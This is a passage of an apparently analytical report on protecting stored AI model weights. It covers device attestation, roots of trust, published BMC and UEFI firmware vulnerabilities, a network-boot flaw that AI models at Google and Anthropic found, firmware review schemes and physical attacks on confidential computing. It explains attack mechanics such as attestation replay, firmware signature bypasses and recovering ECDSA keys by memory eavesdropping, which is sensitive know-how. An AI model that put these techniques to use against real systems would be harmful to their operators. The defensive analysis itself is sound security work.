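SPDM has spread widely among standards, but devices lag behind the specification. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) list several standards that build on it, including ones for PCIe and data-centre NVMe drives, and in 2026 it became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*. Version 1.4, from May 2025, supports signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, but in December 2025 NVIDIA's *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing v4.0* (2025) still listed version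 1.1 for its network devices. The listed commands cover identity and measurements, but none opens an encrypted session. On the H100, by contrast, the driver uses SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which it derives all the keys that protect traffic to the accelerator.

SPDM has had at least one serious flaw. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) modelled the whole of SPDM 1.2 mathematically and used an automated prover to find an attack that completely broke authentication for devices that share a secret key in advance. The attack worked on DMTF's reference code, and DMTF rated the flaw critical and fixed it. The researchers had earlier proved each mode of the protocol secure separately, and missed the attack because it mixes messages from two modes. Their later proof covers the corrected protocol with all its modes together, but it assumes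 perfect cryptography and doesn't show that any particular drive or network card implements the protocol correctly.

### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Most roots of trust are closed designs. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the H100's root of trust works from patents, conference talks and the driver's behaviour, and couldn't establish for certain which of its internal processors handles attestation. They also scanned the accelerator's control registers with confidential computing switched on. Nearly all returned zero, as NVIDIA intends, but 1,042 fields returned other values, and NVIDIA has published no description of what most of these registers do.

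Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source roots of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as a block of circuitry that a company can build into a larger chip, such as a server processor or an accelerator. It follows the DICE standard, measures the firmware that the rest of the chip will run and signs reports about it. Caliptra's own firmware needs a signature from the chip's vendor and can also require one from the owner, which lets a cloud provider block a release it hasn't approved. OpenTitan began at Google and is now run by the non-profit lowRISC. It started as a complete security chip that sits beside the main processor, and now also has a version that can be built into larger chips.

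Both projects publish the source code of the circuit and of its firmware, so anyone can look for mistakes or hidden functions. To make the chip, a factory turns the design into a physical layout and adds its own proprietary components, such as memory cells and analogue circuits. The manufacturer then loads the secrets and keys in private. With Caliptra, the design of the surrounding chip normally stays closed as well, including the parts that handle weights.

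Adoption is still uneven. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, developed an OpenTitan chip and began producing it in 2025, but for Chromebooks rather than the servers that store model weights. Caliptra's founders make many of the most important chips in AI data centres, but their support for the project doesn't show that a particular server contains it. To confirm this, a buyer would need the manufacturer to name the exact product and Caliptra version. The H100 relies on NVIDIA's own root-of-trust design and, in some servers, Microchip's chip.

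### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies firmware but doesn't show whether it is secure. The AMI firmware that NVIDIA's researchers exploited was a genuine product, so a correct measurement would have matched its reference value. Attestation also misses malicious code that a supplier's engineer slips into an official release, because the manufacturer signs the release and publishes its hash as the reference value, and verifiers that use that value accept it. An owner can approve fewer versions, but has little basis for choosing among them without the source code.

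For the H100, NVIDIA runs nearly everything the attestation verdict depends on: the root certificate and the services that report revoked certificates and supply reference values. This is convenient, and probably safer than having each customer collect its own hashes. But an insider or intruder who controlled enough of NVIDIA's signing keys could make malicious firmware pass attestation everywhere. NIST advises manufacturers to plan for the theft of a signing key, for example by having a way to replace the corresponding public key in devices already sold.

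An attacker who can't forge new firmware may install an old version with a publicly known flaw, because its signature is still valid. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the usual defence, rollback protection, in which the device stores a minimum version number in secure memory and refuses anything older. They also warn that a physical attacker can defeat secure boot by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage to make it skip the signature check.

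The verifier can't be relied on to catch old firmware by itself. On the H100, it reads the version numbers from the report and downloads the matching reference values, so old firmware is compared with old values and would presumably pass. To prevent this, NVIDIA has to revoke the old reference files, or the owner's policy has to set a minimum version. Operators have a reason to delay raising the minimum, since doing so before every server is updated would lock the outdated servers out of the weights.

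Most measurements are taken at boot, so they may miss an attack that happens later. Hristozov and colleagues demonstrated this on a small microcontroller that uses DICE. They attacked the application firmware while it was running and had their malware copy the valid attestation key into permanent storage. At the next boot, DICE correctly derived a different key because the firmware had changed. The malware overwrote the new key with the saved one and continued to pass attestation.

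Their experiment used a programming error they had planted, on a chip with few of a server's protections. It also depended on the application being able to read the attestation key. On the H100, according to NVIDIA's patents, only a dedicated security processor can read the device's identity key, which should make the same attack much harder. But attackers don't need to steal the key if they can take over genuine firmware in memory after boot. The recorded measurements are still correct, and requesting them every hour would return the same values. SPDM now has a message that lets a device report a changed measurement. This helps only if the device measures itself again and the attacker doesn't control the code that sends the message.

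A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. Suppose an administrator has compromised one server but not its neighbour. Malware on the compromised server can forward the verifier's challenge to the neighbour and send back the neighbour's report, which has a valid signature and the right random number. The security researcher Bryan Parno described this in 2008 as a cuckoo attack. The main defence is the public key in the processor's report. The key service encrypts the data key with that public key, so the compromised server can't decrypt it.

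Attestation does not show where a machine is. A genuine server in a thief's laboratory gives the same report as one in a guarded data centre. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys from genuine hardware, which lets an attacker sign any report they like. Owners can keep a list of the devices they have installed and accept reports only from those. NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34 describes how to check that a delivered computer contains the components its maker installed. The check compares the machine with information the vendor stored in it, so it is aimed at tampering after the computer left the vendor and would do little against an insider at the vendor.

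### Who checks the first component

Every chain of checks starts with a component that nothing else has checked, called the root of trust. NIST says it has to behave correctly "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Guo and Tomlinson describe a hardware root of trust as immutable, which would at least mean that it can't go wrong after it leaves the factory. The Trusted Computing Group's specification, however, allows manufacturers to update the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), and says such an update should not change the Compound Device Identifier (CDI), from which the device's keys are derived. An owner who watched only those keys would then be unable to tell whether an update had repaired a flaw or added a back door.

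Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic version of the problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is the program that translates human-readable source code into the instructions a machine runs. Thompson described changing one so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete them from the source. After that, people could read every line of source for the compiler and the login program, find nothing wrong, compile both and still get the back door.

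Reading the source code is therefore not enough if the tools that process it may be malicious. Thompson added that malicious changes become harder to find at lower levels of the system, such as processor microcode. A root of trust depends on even more tools, since engineers use one set to compile its firmware and another to turn its circuit design into a layout.

David A. Wheeler developed the best-known way to check a compiler for hidden changes, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler of unrelated origin, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The tester compares this output bit for bit with what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. If the two are identical, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden change. This works for firmware tools because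 compilers can be made to give exactly repeatable results. Chips have no simple equivalent, because nobody can expect to compare copies of the same circuit from two factories bit for bit.

Petrie and Aarne propose a processor that would sit beside an accelerator and verify how developers use it. They argue that its design should be open so that outsiders can audit it for back doors. Their argument concerns rival countries that have to trust the same chip, but it also applies fairly well to a company that rents servers from a competitor. Publishing a design makes it harder to hide something in the source, but an owner still has to physically inspect the chip in the server to find out whether it matches the published design.

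Another approach is to have several independent roots check one another. The H100 has a simple form of this in servers that include the Microchip chip, where that chip and the accelerator's own read-only code both verify the same early firmware. If a hidden flaw in one let unsigned firmware through, the other should still reject it. However, both presumably accept anything NVIDIA has signed, so the second check does not protect against a stolen NVIDIA key or a malicious official release.

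Independent roots must also check the same component to help in this way. A server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA accelerator has roots of trust from two companies, but each chip handles unencrypted weights, so an attacker only has to compromise one of them. Caliptra's optional owner signature suits the problem better because malicious firmware would need approval from two organisations. For its approval to add protection, the owner would have to review the source code, compile it independently and confirm that the result matches the file it is about to sign.

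## Flaws found in server firmware by researchers and auditors

Attestation can show that a server runs the firmware its manufacturer released, but that firmware may contain flaws. Researchers have found serious ones in BMC firmware from AMI, Supermicro and HPE, in the open-source alternative OpenBMC, and in EDK II, the code most manufacturers base their UEFI firmware on.

These studies are weak evidence about how common such flaws are, because researchers pick products in which they expect to find flaws and seldom publish searches that find nothing. They are much better evidence about what access an attacker needs and what the attacker could do with a flaw. None of them shows that anyone has planted an implant, since a server can have flaws that nobody has ever used. Malicious code installed earlier can also keep running after a server is fully patched.

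### From the management network to the server's disk

NVIDIA researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits. Their study is especially relevant to stored weights because they followed the attack through to the server's own disk. They had no source code, so they reverse-engineered a firmware image and found mistakes ranging from careless password handling to memory corruption, in which malformed input overwrites part of a running program.

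The worst flaw could be exploited without logging in. The BMC copied input from login attempts into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length, and the team used the overflow to run its own code. This was fairly easy because the firmware lacked defences that ordinary computers have had for years, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and refusing to execute data as code. The missing defences are probably more worrying than the number of flaws, which depends partly on how long the team searched. Without these defences, any memory error found later will also be easier to exploit.

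Other attacks started by obtaining a password. The BMC compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so its response time revealed which names existed. When given a valid name, the BMC sent back a hash of that user's password, which the team could use to guess the password offline. This weakness in the IPMI management protocol has been public since 2013. Someone who already had a login could also query the BMC's user database, which stored the encrypted passwords next to the keys to decrypt them.

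The researchers used the BMC's remote console to change how the server started and got a command line on its operating system. Secure Boot was off on this machine, but enabling it might not have stopped them, because the BMC could write directly to the flash chip that holds the UEFI settings. The researchers confirmed by testing that they could turn Secure Boot off that way. The server's disk was unencrypted, so an attacker could have read any model stored on it.

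AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. At the same time, NVIDIA published its own entries in the public vulnerability catalogue (CVEs) so its own customers could act sooner. NVIDIA gives no figure for how many servers have installed the updates.

AMI's BMC firmware, MegaRAC, also contained CVE-2024-54085, which the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025. The flaw was in Redfish, the web-based interface that is gradually replacing IPMI. An attacker could bypass the login by making a request appear to come from a trusted source. They only had to reach the BMC's management interface over the network, or control the server's operating system, which has an internal connection to the BMC. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. AMI released a patch that month, but the server brands had to build it into their own updates.

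In June 2025 CISA added this flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the first BMC flaw listed there. CISA lists a flaw only if it has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, so the entry shows that real attackers use BMCs, which no laboratory study can show. However, CISA published nothing about the victims or what the attackers wanted, and the entry doesn't show that they left an implant or were after model weights.

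In January 2025, Supermicro fixed a flaw that NVIDIA's researchers had reported in how its BMC firmware checks the signatures on updates. An update file contains a table of the regions its signature covers. An attacker could add a table that directed the check to a genuine copy of the data while the BMC installed something else. That September, the security company Binarly showed that the fix was incomplete (CVE-2025-7937) and found a second bypass (CVE-2025-6198) that also defeated the BMC's hardware root of trust. Supermicro issued new firmware and said it knew of no attacks that used either flaw.

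Both bypasses require administrator access to the BMC, which is a barrier to outsiders but not to an insider who already has it. A cloud administrator with the BMC passwords could use such a bypass to install malicious firmware that the BMC accepts as genuine. That firmware would remain even after the administrator left and the company changed every password.

### How many controllers are exposed

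In August 2026 HD Moore, founder of the network-scanning company runZero, presented two scans of BMCs at the Black Hat security conference. According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026), the first found more than 86,000 BMCs with management services open to the public internet, and 54% of them had at least one critical vulnerability. The second covered 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks, and nearly 29% of them, roughly 36,000, had a critical vulnerability.

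As many as 75,000 of the exposed BMCs still had the password-hash weakness from 2013. That is far more than 54% of 86,000, so the critical count evidently excludes this weakness. A manufacturer can't patch it without breaking the IPMI standard, which requires the BMC to send the hash. Operators can switch IPMI off, or set long random passwords that nobody could guess from the hash.

Moore also announced more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Some are in the opening exchange of an IPMI session, where an attacker can skip checks by changing the order of the messages. This gives the attacker limited access to HPE's iLO, Supermicro's BMCs, OpenBMC, and firmware that H3C and NVIDIA derived from OpenBMC, and the attacker can then use further flaws to take full control. Another flaw is that the BMC reads a message's own header to decide whether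 to authenticate and decrypt it, when it should follow what the two sides agreed at the start of the session.

TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* adds that many of the new flaws require a login, although some smaller ones don't, and that Moore was withholding the details until manufacturers had fixed them. It describes the 54% as BMCs with at least one of the flaws Moore found, whereas TechSpot's account of the figure includes all critical flaws, not just the new ones. TechSpot's version seems more likely because it fits how both outlets describe the internal scan.

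In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed runZero's findings on OpenBMC, including critical flaws that let an attacker bypass authentication or gain higher privileges. Because OpenBMC's source code is public, anyone could have looked for these flaws, and large operators that use OpenBMC can at least repair it themselves without waiting for a supplier.

The internet scan probably covered few of the servers that hold the most valuable weights, because a well-run AI data centre keeps its BMCs on a separate management network, as NVIDIA recommends, where the scan wouldn't find them. The internal figure is more relevant because it measures what an attacker or insider would find after getting onto such a network. But TechSpot gives no separate number for AI data centres, and runZero sells a product for finding exposed devices, so the companies it scanned may not be typical.

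### An 18-year-old flaw in network boot

On 22 October 2026, TianoCore, the open-source project that maintains EDK II, published an advisory on CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in the code that starts a server over the network. It rated the severity at 9.5 out of 10. Reports that month called the flaw 16 years old, while reports from the end of November called it 18 years old and said AI models at Google and Anthropic had found it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) explains the difference. The site's earlier article counted from November 2010, when the code reached the part of EDK II that handles the newer internet protocol, IPv6. Google and Anthropic traced the underlying mistake, a wrong calculation of a message's length, to April 2008.

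A server that boots over the network loads its operating system from another machine instead of its own drive. Operators use this to set up or reinstall many servers at once. While a vulnerable server is booting this way, an attacker who can reach it can send oversized error messages that overflow a buffer in the firmware, without needing a password. The attacker can always crash the server and stop it from starting, but to run code on it, they also need to know which build of the firmware it has.

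Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, concludes that the attack takes some insider knowledge, because the attacker has only moments to act and must tailor the attack to the particular hardware. The people who install servers in a data centre have that knowledge, and they also know when a server will be reinstalled and have access to the network it will boot from.

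Google's engineers built a working attack in the laboratory. Their code repaired the memory it had corrupted, to keep the server from crashing, and then altered the firmware's signature checks. The server started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on. Reyes (2026) points out in *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot* that this shows the bypass works against vulnerable firmware in one laboratory, and that success on another machine depends on its build.

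An attack like this could also weaken the protection that attestation gives to encrypted weights. It changes the firmware only in memory, so the copy in flash would still match its reference value. The running firmware also records the hash of the operating system before starting it. An attacker who controls the firmware could in principle record the hash of the genuine operating system and start a different one, which might then receive the data key for the weights. The Hacker News describes only a bypass of the signature checks, so this further step is an inference from how measured boot works.

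The malicious code runs only once, but Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), quoting an Ars Technica report, warns that it could install other code that runs each time the server starts.

In January 2024 the security company Quarkslab published nine flaws in the IPv6 functions of EDK II's network code, under the name PixieFail. SecurityWeek reported that PixieFail affected Insyde, AMI, Intel and Phoenix, and that Quarkslab released code to trigger seven of the nine flaws. Network boot began in 1998 with a few simple protocols, and the addition of IPv6 in 2010 brought in many more, which gave attackers more code to target. The package that contains the network code has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it the most important of its unmaintained packages.

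### From a corrected line of code to a patched server

TianoCore merged the fix into EDK II on 15 October 2026 and included it in the stable release at the end of November. Server owners can't install that release. The fix has to pass through the firmware's supply chain, and the server brand then has to test and sign a new image for each model. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) lists how far the fix had got by 2 December.

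| Supplier | State of the fix |
|---|---|
| HPE | Fixed firmware for several server lines, including ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12, built on 11 to 13 November |
| Supermicro | Fixed firmware for individual models; for many older boards only on request |
| Microsoft's Project Mu, a hardened version of EDK II | Fixed on 26 October |
| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable releases unfixed or awaiting evaluation |
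| Amazon Linux | Version 2 fixed on 30 October; version 2023 not affected |

The Linux entries concern firmware for virtual machines. Updating it protects the virtual machines that use it, but not the physical server they run on. An operator who relied on TianoCore's documents might not have known that a fix existed. According to Reyes, in early December the project's advisory still listed the flaw as unpatched, and the notes for the stable release didn't mention it.

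Anthropic estimates that critical UEFI fixes take six to 12 months or longer to reach machines in use, and its *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns of a delay of months for the fix to the flaw it describes. Other flaws have also been slow to resolve. CERT/CC notified AMI and Cisco of a different weakness in UEFI firmware on 8 April 2026 and was still updating their entries on 8 September. That weakness was in the safeguards that should keep the UEFI Shell, a command line built into the firmware, from starting while Secure Boot is on. According to CERT/CC, an attacker could exploit it to run unauthorised software during startup.

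Some of the delay is the operator's choice. The hosts of an Eclypsium podcast discuss how manufacturers bundle many changes into one large update. To fix a few flaws, an operator may have to accept new default settings and compatibility problems, and test everything again. Installing UEFI firmware also usually means restarting the server, so an operator running a training job across thousands of accelerators has a strong incentive to wait for a planned stop.

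Operators can reduce the risk while they wait for new firmware. ThreatRoundup recommends turning off network boot on servers that start from a local disk and isolating the network used to set up the others. It also suggests filtering out only oversized error messages on that network, since blocking all error messages would disrupt normal traffic. Red Hat says that servers already running, or starting from a local disk, are not exposed to this attack. No one had reported a real attack by 2 December, although three public code repositories reportedly contained exploits. ThreatRoundup cites an automated estimate of a 1.7% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. That estimate covers attacks of every kind and seems unlikely to account for a state that wants one particular model.

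### What AI-assisted search changes

Until recently, people looking for flaws relied mainly on reading code and on two kinds of automatic tool, static analysers and fuzzers. A static analyser checks source code for suspicious patterns without running it. A fuzzer runs the program on enormous numbers of random or malformed inputs to try to make it crash. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by InfoQ (2026), says that analysers produce long lists of possible bugs that take a lot of work to check, and that the crashes fuzzers find can remain unexplained for months. An AI agent can form a hypothesis about a flaw, test it, and describe how an attacker's input would reach the faulty code.

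Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, relays Anthropic's account that the EDK II flaw went unnoticed even though maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Google's firmware team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a result, the system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the code. Anthropic's unreleased research model found the flaw in early September from the source code alone. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the patch for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all of these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

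Two companies found the same 18-year-old flaw within about four months of each other. This suggests that a third party with a comparable model could have found it too, and TianoCore's maintainers now argue that keeping such discoveries secret achieves little. The argument has some force, but the coincidence is less striking because both teams had good reasons to look at this package. PixieFail had already drawn attention to it, and TianoCore had named it as a priority that February. The two discoveries are weaker evidence of how quickly two groups would find the same flaw in a drive controller whose source code is secret.

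There is also a case for keeping flaws secret until patches are ready. Google and Anthropic had planned to disclose this one in January 2027, which would have given manufacturers time to prepare their firmware. The plan failed because in September AMI publicly posted a correction with a description of the flaw. TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October, and HPE's first fixed builds came about three weeks later. During that time, a capable attacker could study the correction and work out the attack, while HPE's customers had no fix to install. But a flaw kept secret for eight months is known to engineers at many suppliers, any of whom could misuse it or pass it on.

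AI helps defenders write fixes, but most of the delay comes afterwards, in testing, signing and installing them. Faster discovery of firmware flaws therefore probably favours attackers at first. The hosts of Eclypsium's podcast similarly say that AI may speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. Operators that build their own firmware from EDK II or OpenBMC are better placed because they can install a fix without waiting for anyone else to sign it.

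Human review is another limit. Anthropic publishes running totals of the possible flaws its models have found in software of all kinds. At one count, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. If the rest were equally reliable, nearly 30,000 more real flaws had yet to be reviewed, although the true number is lower if reviewers started with the most convincing ones. An attacker needs less checking, because one working flaw is enough and a false alarm wastes little time.

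### Independent reviews and the new requirements

Buyers who want to check firmware before installing it can ask for an independent review. In 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), in which large data centre operators and their suppliers agree on common hardware designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement, or S.A.F.E. A manufacturer has its device reviewed by a security firm that OCP has approved. The reviewers look for vulnerabilities in the code and, in the most demanding type of review, test whether the hardware resists physical attacks. Manufacturers are supposed to repeat the review as the firmware changes.

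The results appear in a short public report, which includes a hash of the firmware that the reviewers examined. An operator can compare this hash with a server's attestation to check that the server runs the same version. This partly answers the objection that attestation only identifies firmware, because an independent firm has reviewed the version that the hash identifies.

S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a report confirms that a competent review took place and records its findings, but leaves buyers to decide which security properties a device ought to have. OCP addressed this in January 2026 with version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a list of requirements for each kind of device. Reviewers can now check a device against the list as well as search it for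 flaws. The article promotes a review service sold by the test-equipment company Keysight, so it may be too optimistic about how widely buyers will adopt the scheme.

Many of the requirements address weaknesses that researchers have already exploited. Every device must block rollback to older firmware. A root of trust must measure the firmware and report the result through SPDM. Servers need a dedicated root of trust for booting and updates, preferably Caliptra, and their memory must support hardware encryption. Production firmware must have signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

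Current products may take years to comply. S.O.L.I.D. requires SPDM 1.5 or later, while NVIDIA's documentation for its network devices still listed version 1.1 a month before the requirements came out. A manufacturer can't add a root of trust to a finished chip, so the hardware requirements mostly affect future designs. Semiconductor Engineering therefore suggests having reviewers assess a design before the manufacturer writes any code or produces a chip.

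For drives, S.O.L.I.D. requires support for TCG Opal, the standard that Meijer and van Gastel blamed for much of the broken encryption they found. Support for Opal is therefore little evidence that a drive protects its key properly, and the buyer still depends on the reviewers to find out. S.O.L.I.D. also exempts drives and network cards from the root-of-trust requirements for servers and accelerators, even though both may handle unencrypted weights. Those requirements include resistance to fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to make it skip a check.

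The requirements are also less strict than words like "must" suggest. If a device fails one, the reviewers record whether they still consider it secure. This is sensible, since a rigid list would reject some good designs, but it means a buyer has to read the explanation and can't just check that a report exists.

Semiconductor Engineering gives no figure for how many products have public reports. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, because each report covers particular firmware for a particular device, and one DGX B300 has 21 separately versioned firmware items. An operator would have to match each item to a report, and do so again after every update. A short report with few findings may reflect either careful engineering or extensive repairs, because manufacturers can fix problems before the report is published. The article advises them to start early so that they can do this,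 which is good for security.

Reviewers also examine the device outside the environment where it will run, so they can't know whether an operator will leave its BMC reachable from the whole company network or reuse one password across a fleet. Those conditions make many of the BMC flaws exploitable. Reviewers may also miss flaws, as earlier auditors missed the one in EDK II's network code.

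## Physical attacks on confidential computing

An attacker who takes over a server through its BMC or UEFI firmware can normally read anything the server has decrypted. Confidential computing should protect the weights even from this attacker, because the processor and the accelerator stop the host's software and administrators from reading the memory where the weights are in use. Since 2024, researchers have broken this protection several times by tampering with servers' memory modules, mostly with equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. Intel and AMD reply that they never designed these products to resist somebody who can open the server, which data centre technicians do as part of their job.

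### How the hardware shuts out the host

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the software that divides the machine among virtual machines) can read everything in memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The processor also controls access to each page of memory. AMD's design keeps a table of which virtual machine owns which page. In Intel's design, trusted firmware called the TDX module manages the page tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones.

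The accelerator can't read this private memory either, so the weights have to pass through a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both sides can reach. Gu and colleagues traced how this works on NVIDIA's H100. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data before putting it in the buffer, and the accelerator decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Each side advances a counter with every transfer, so replaying a recorded transfer fails. A firewall in the accelerator stops the host from reading the protected region over PCIe. On the newer Blackwell generation, NVIDIA also encrypts traffic on NVLink, the fast link between accelerators.

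The weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator, where the firewall and the packaging protect them. The packaging puts the memory chips beside the processor under layers of dense wiring. Gu and colleagues consider an attack on that memory technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

Before NVIDIA introduced this design, weights crossed PCIe unencrypted. The Hermes attack, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, showed that someone who records the bus traffic can reconstruct a neural network from it, with "lossless inference accuracy" according to the paper's title. Encrypting the bus makes this eavesdropping much harder, though the host can still see when data moves and roughly how much.

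### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight B200 accelerators and an Intel processor with TDX. They work for Confidential.ai and may have hoped for a low figure, but they ran each workload twice on the same machine, changing only whether confidential mode was on, and published the unfavourable results too.

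| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one accelerator, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four accelerators, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight accelerators, same model | About 3% |
| Answering requests on one accelerator, unpatched software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

The large slowdown with unpatched software comes mainly from encrypted commands. Each command the host sends to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and producing one word or word fragment can take nearly 200 commands. In a synthetic test, this made each step take 2.41 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as a single command reduced this to 1.04 times. Training is slower because the accelerators constantly exchange results over the encrypted links, and no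 software setting removes that delay. At these rates, a 90-day training run would take at least nine or ten days longer.

Loading the weights is less of a problem. Encrypted transfers reached about 10 GB per second per accelerator, so each accelerator's share of Kimi-K2.7-Code, about 37 GiB, would load in about four seconds. But that model needs two servers, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure encrypted traffic between servers. For a model that fits in one server, performance is no longer a good reason to answer requests with confidential computing off.

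### What NVIDIA's design leaves visible

Gu and colleagues captured the traffic on six routes between the virtual machine and an H100, and found small leaks on most of them. For example, the driver encrypts the commands it sends to the accelerator's control processor but not their positions in the queue. A malicious host can therefore follow the commands' progress. By changing the queue positions, it might also make the accelerator skip, repeat or reorder commands.

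The accelerator is also supposed to erase memory after a program finishes with it. The driver signs the erase commands, so the host can't alter them, but nothing protects the signal that the erasure is complete. If a host forged that signal, the driver might treat leftover weights as erased while they were still in memory. The researchers didn't recover any weights in their experiments. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

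Gu and colleagues could not assess the most important route, which carries weights through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its accelerators. Much of CUDA is closed source, so they could only infer how it protects the weights, and they rated both the secrecy and the integrity of this route as unknown. Asad and Grunseid provide some reassuring evidence. While moving 8.25 GiB from an accelerator to the host, they counted calls to the encryption library that decrypted 8.44 GiB, which suggests that the software encrypts bulk data as NVIDIA says. But weights mostly travel in the other direction, and the count doesn't show whether the encryption is free of mistakes.

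The H100 checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, but Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, load their internal controller's firmware from a file supplied by the operating system without checking a signature. An attack called MOLE used this gap to defeat research designs for TEEs on these GPUs. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel can replace the firmware, copy data out of protected memory at over 40 MB per second, and alter a model's answers without any visible sign. At that speed, copying a 4 GB model, which a phone can run, would take under two minutes.

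Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, moves the check into the most privileged software on the chip, which the operating system can't modify. That software verifies the manufacturer's signature and the version number, loads the firmware, and locks the memory that holds it, so that nobody can replace it between the check and its use. In an emulation on Google's Colab service, rather than on a real GPU, the check took 1.34 milliseconds on average. Hasan says the problem also affects cloud accelerators, but this seems doubtful for NVIDIA's data centre chips, which already verify signatures. MOLE is a better warning about new accelerators from smaller companies, whose buyers should ask who verifies the firmware of every controller on the chip.

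### Why fast memory encryption leaks

Processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, using much the same method as disk encryption. In simplified form:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with the virtual machine's key, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. T depends on the block's physical address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext to the memory module twice.

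An attacker who can watch the wires between processor and memory can exploit this by building a dictionary. They arrange for known values to be written to an address, record the ciphertext of each, and later recognise a value when its ciphertext reappears at that address. This works only when the secret has fairly few possible values. A 16-byte block of weights has far too many for a dictionary, so this kind of eavesdropping doesn't reveal the weights directly.

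Cryptographic keys are more exposed, even though they are random, because software uses them in small steps. To sign an attestation report with the common ECDSA method, the processor picks a secret random number k. It then works through k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects one entry from a short table. An eavesdropper who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can see which one the processor used, and so recover k piece by piece. The signing key then follows from simple arithmetic:

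signing key = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the report, and n is a public constant. An attacker who knows k can calculate the key from a single signed report and then sign any other report.

The second weakness is that the encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, so the processor can't detect whether it is reading the latest version of a block. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at the address it came from. An attacker who can put it back, or stop new data from replacing it, can make a program continue with out-of-date information. Asad and Grunseid say that TDX detects replay, but Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption does not protect against replay by physical attackers.

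Intel's older SGX technology, which protects part of a program in an area called an enclave, had a stronger design on desktop and laptop processors. It changed the encryption with every write and also detected replay. This required the processor to track the current version of every piece of memory and protect that record too. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this design on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. If the processor tracks memory in 64-byte pieces, that increase raises the number of pieces from about 8 million to about 17 billion.

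### From BadRAM to DDRop

BadRAM, published in 2024, used a memory module that reported false information about its size and layout, which servers read from each module at startup. False information can create aliases, which are two addresses that lead to the same physical memory. An attacker can then use the second address to reach data that the processor protects only at the first. Gu and colleagues list BadRAM among the attacks on SEV-SNP. HEAL Security's *New Battering RAM Attack Bypasses Latest Defenses* reports that manufacturers responded with stricter checks at startup.

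Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, got around those checks in 2025. The researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. Intel says this gives arbitrary access to SGX-protected memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes how the same team used replay to break attestation on SEV-SNP. Battering RAM works only with DDR4 memory, which most new servers no longer use.

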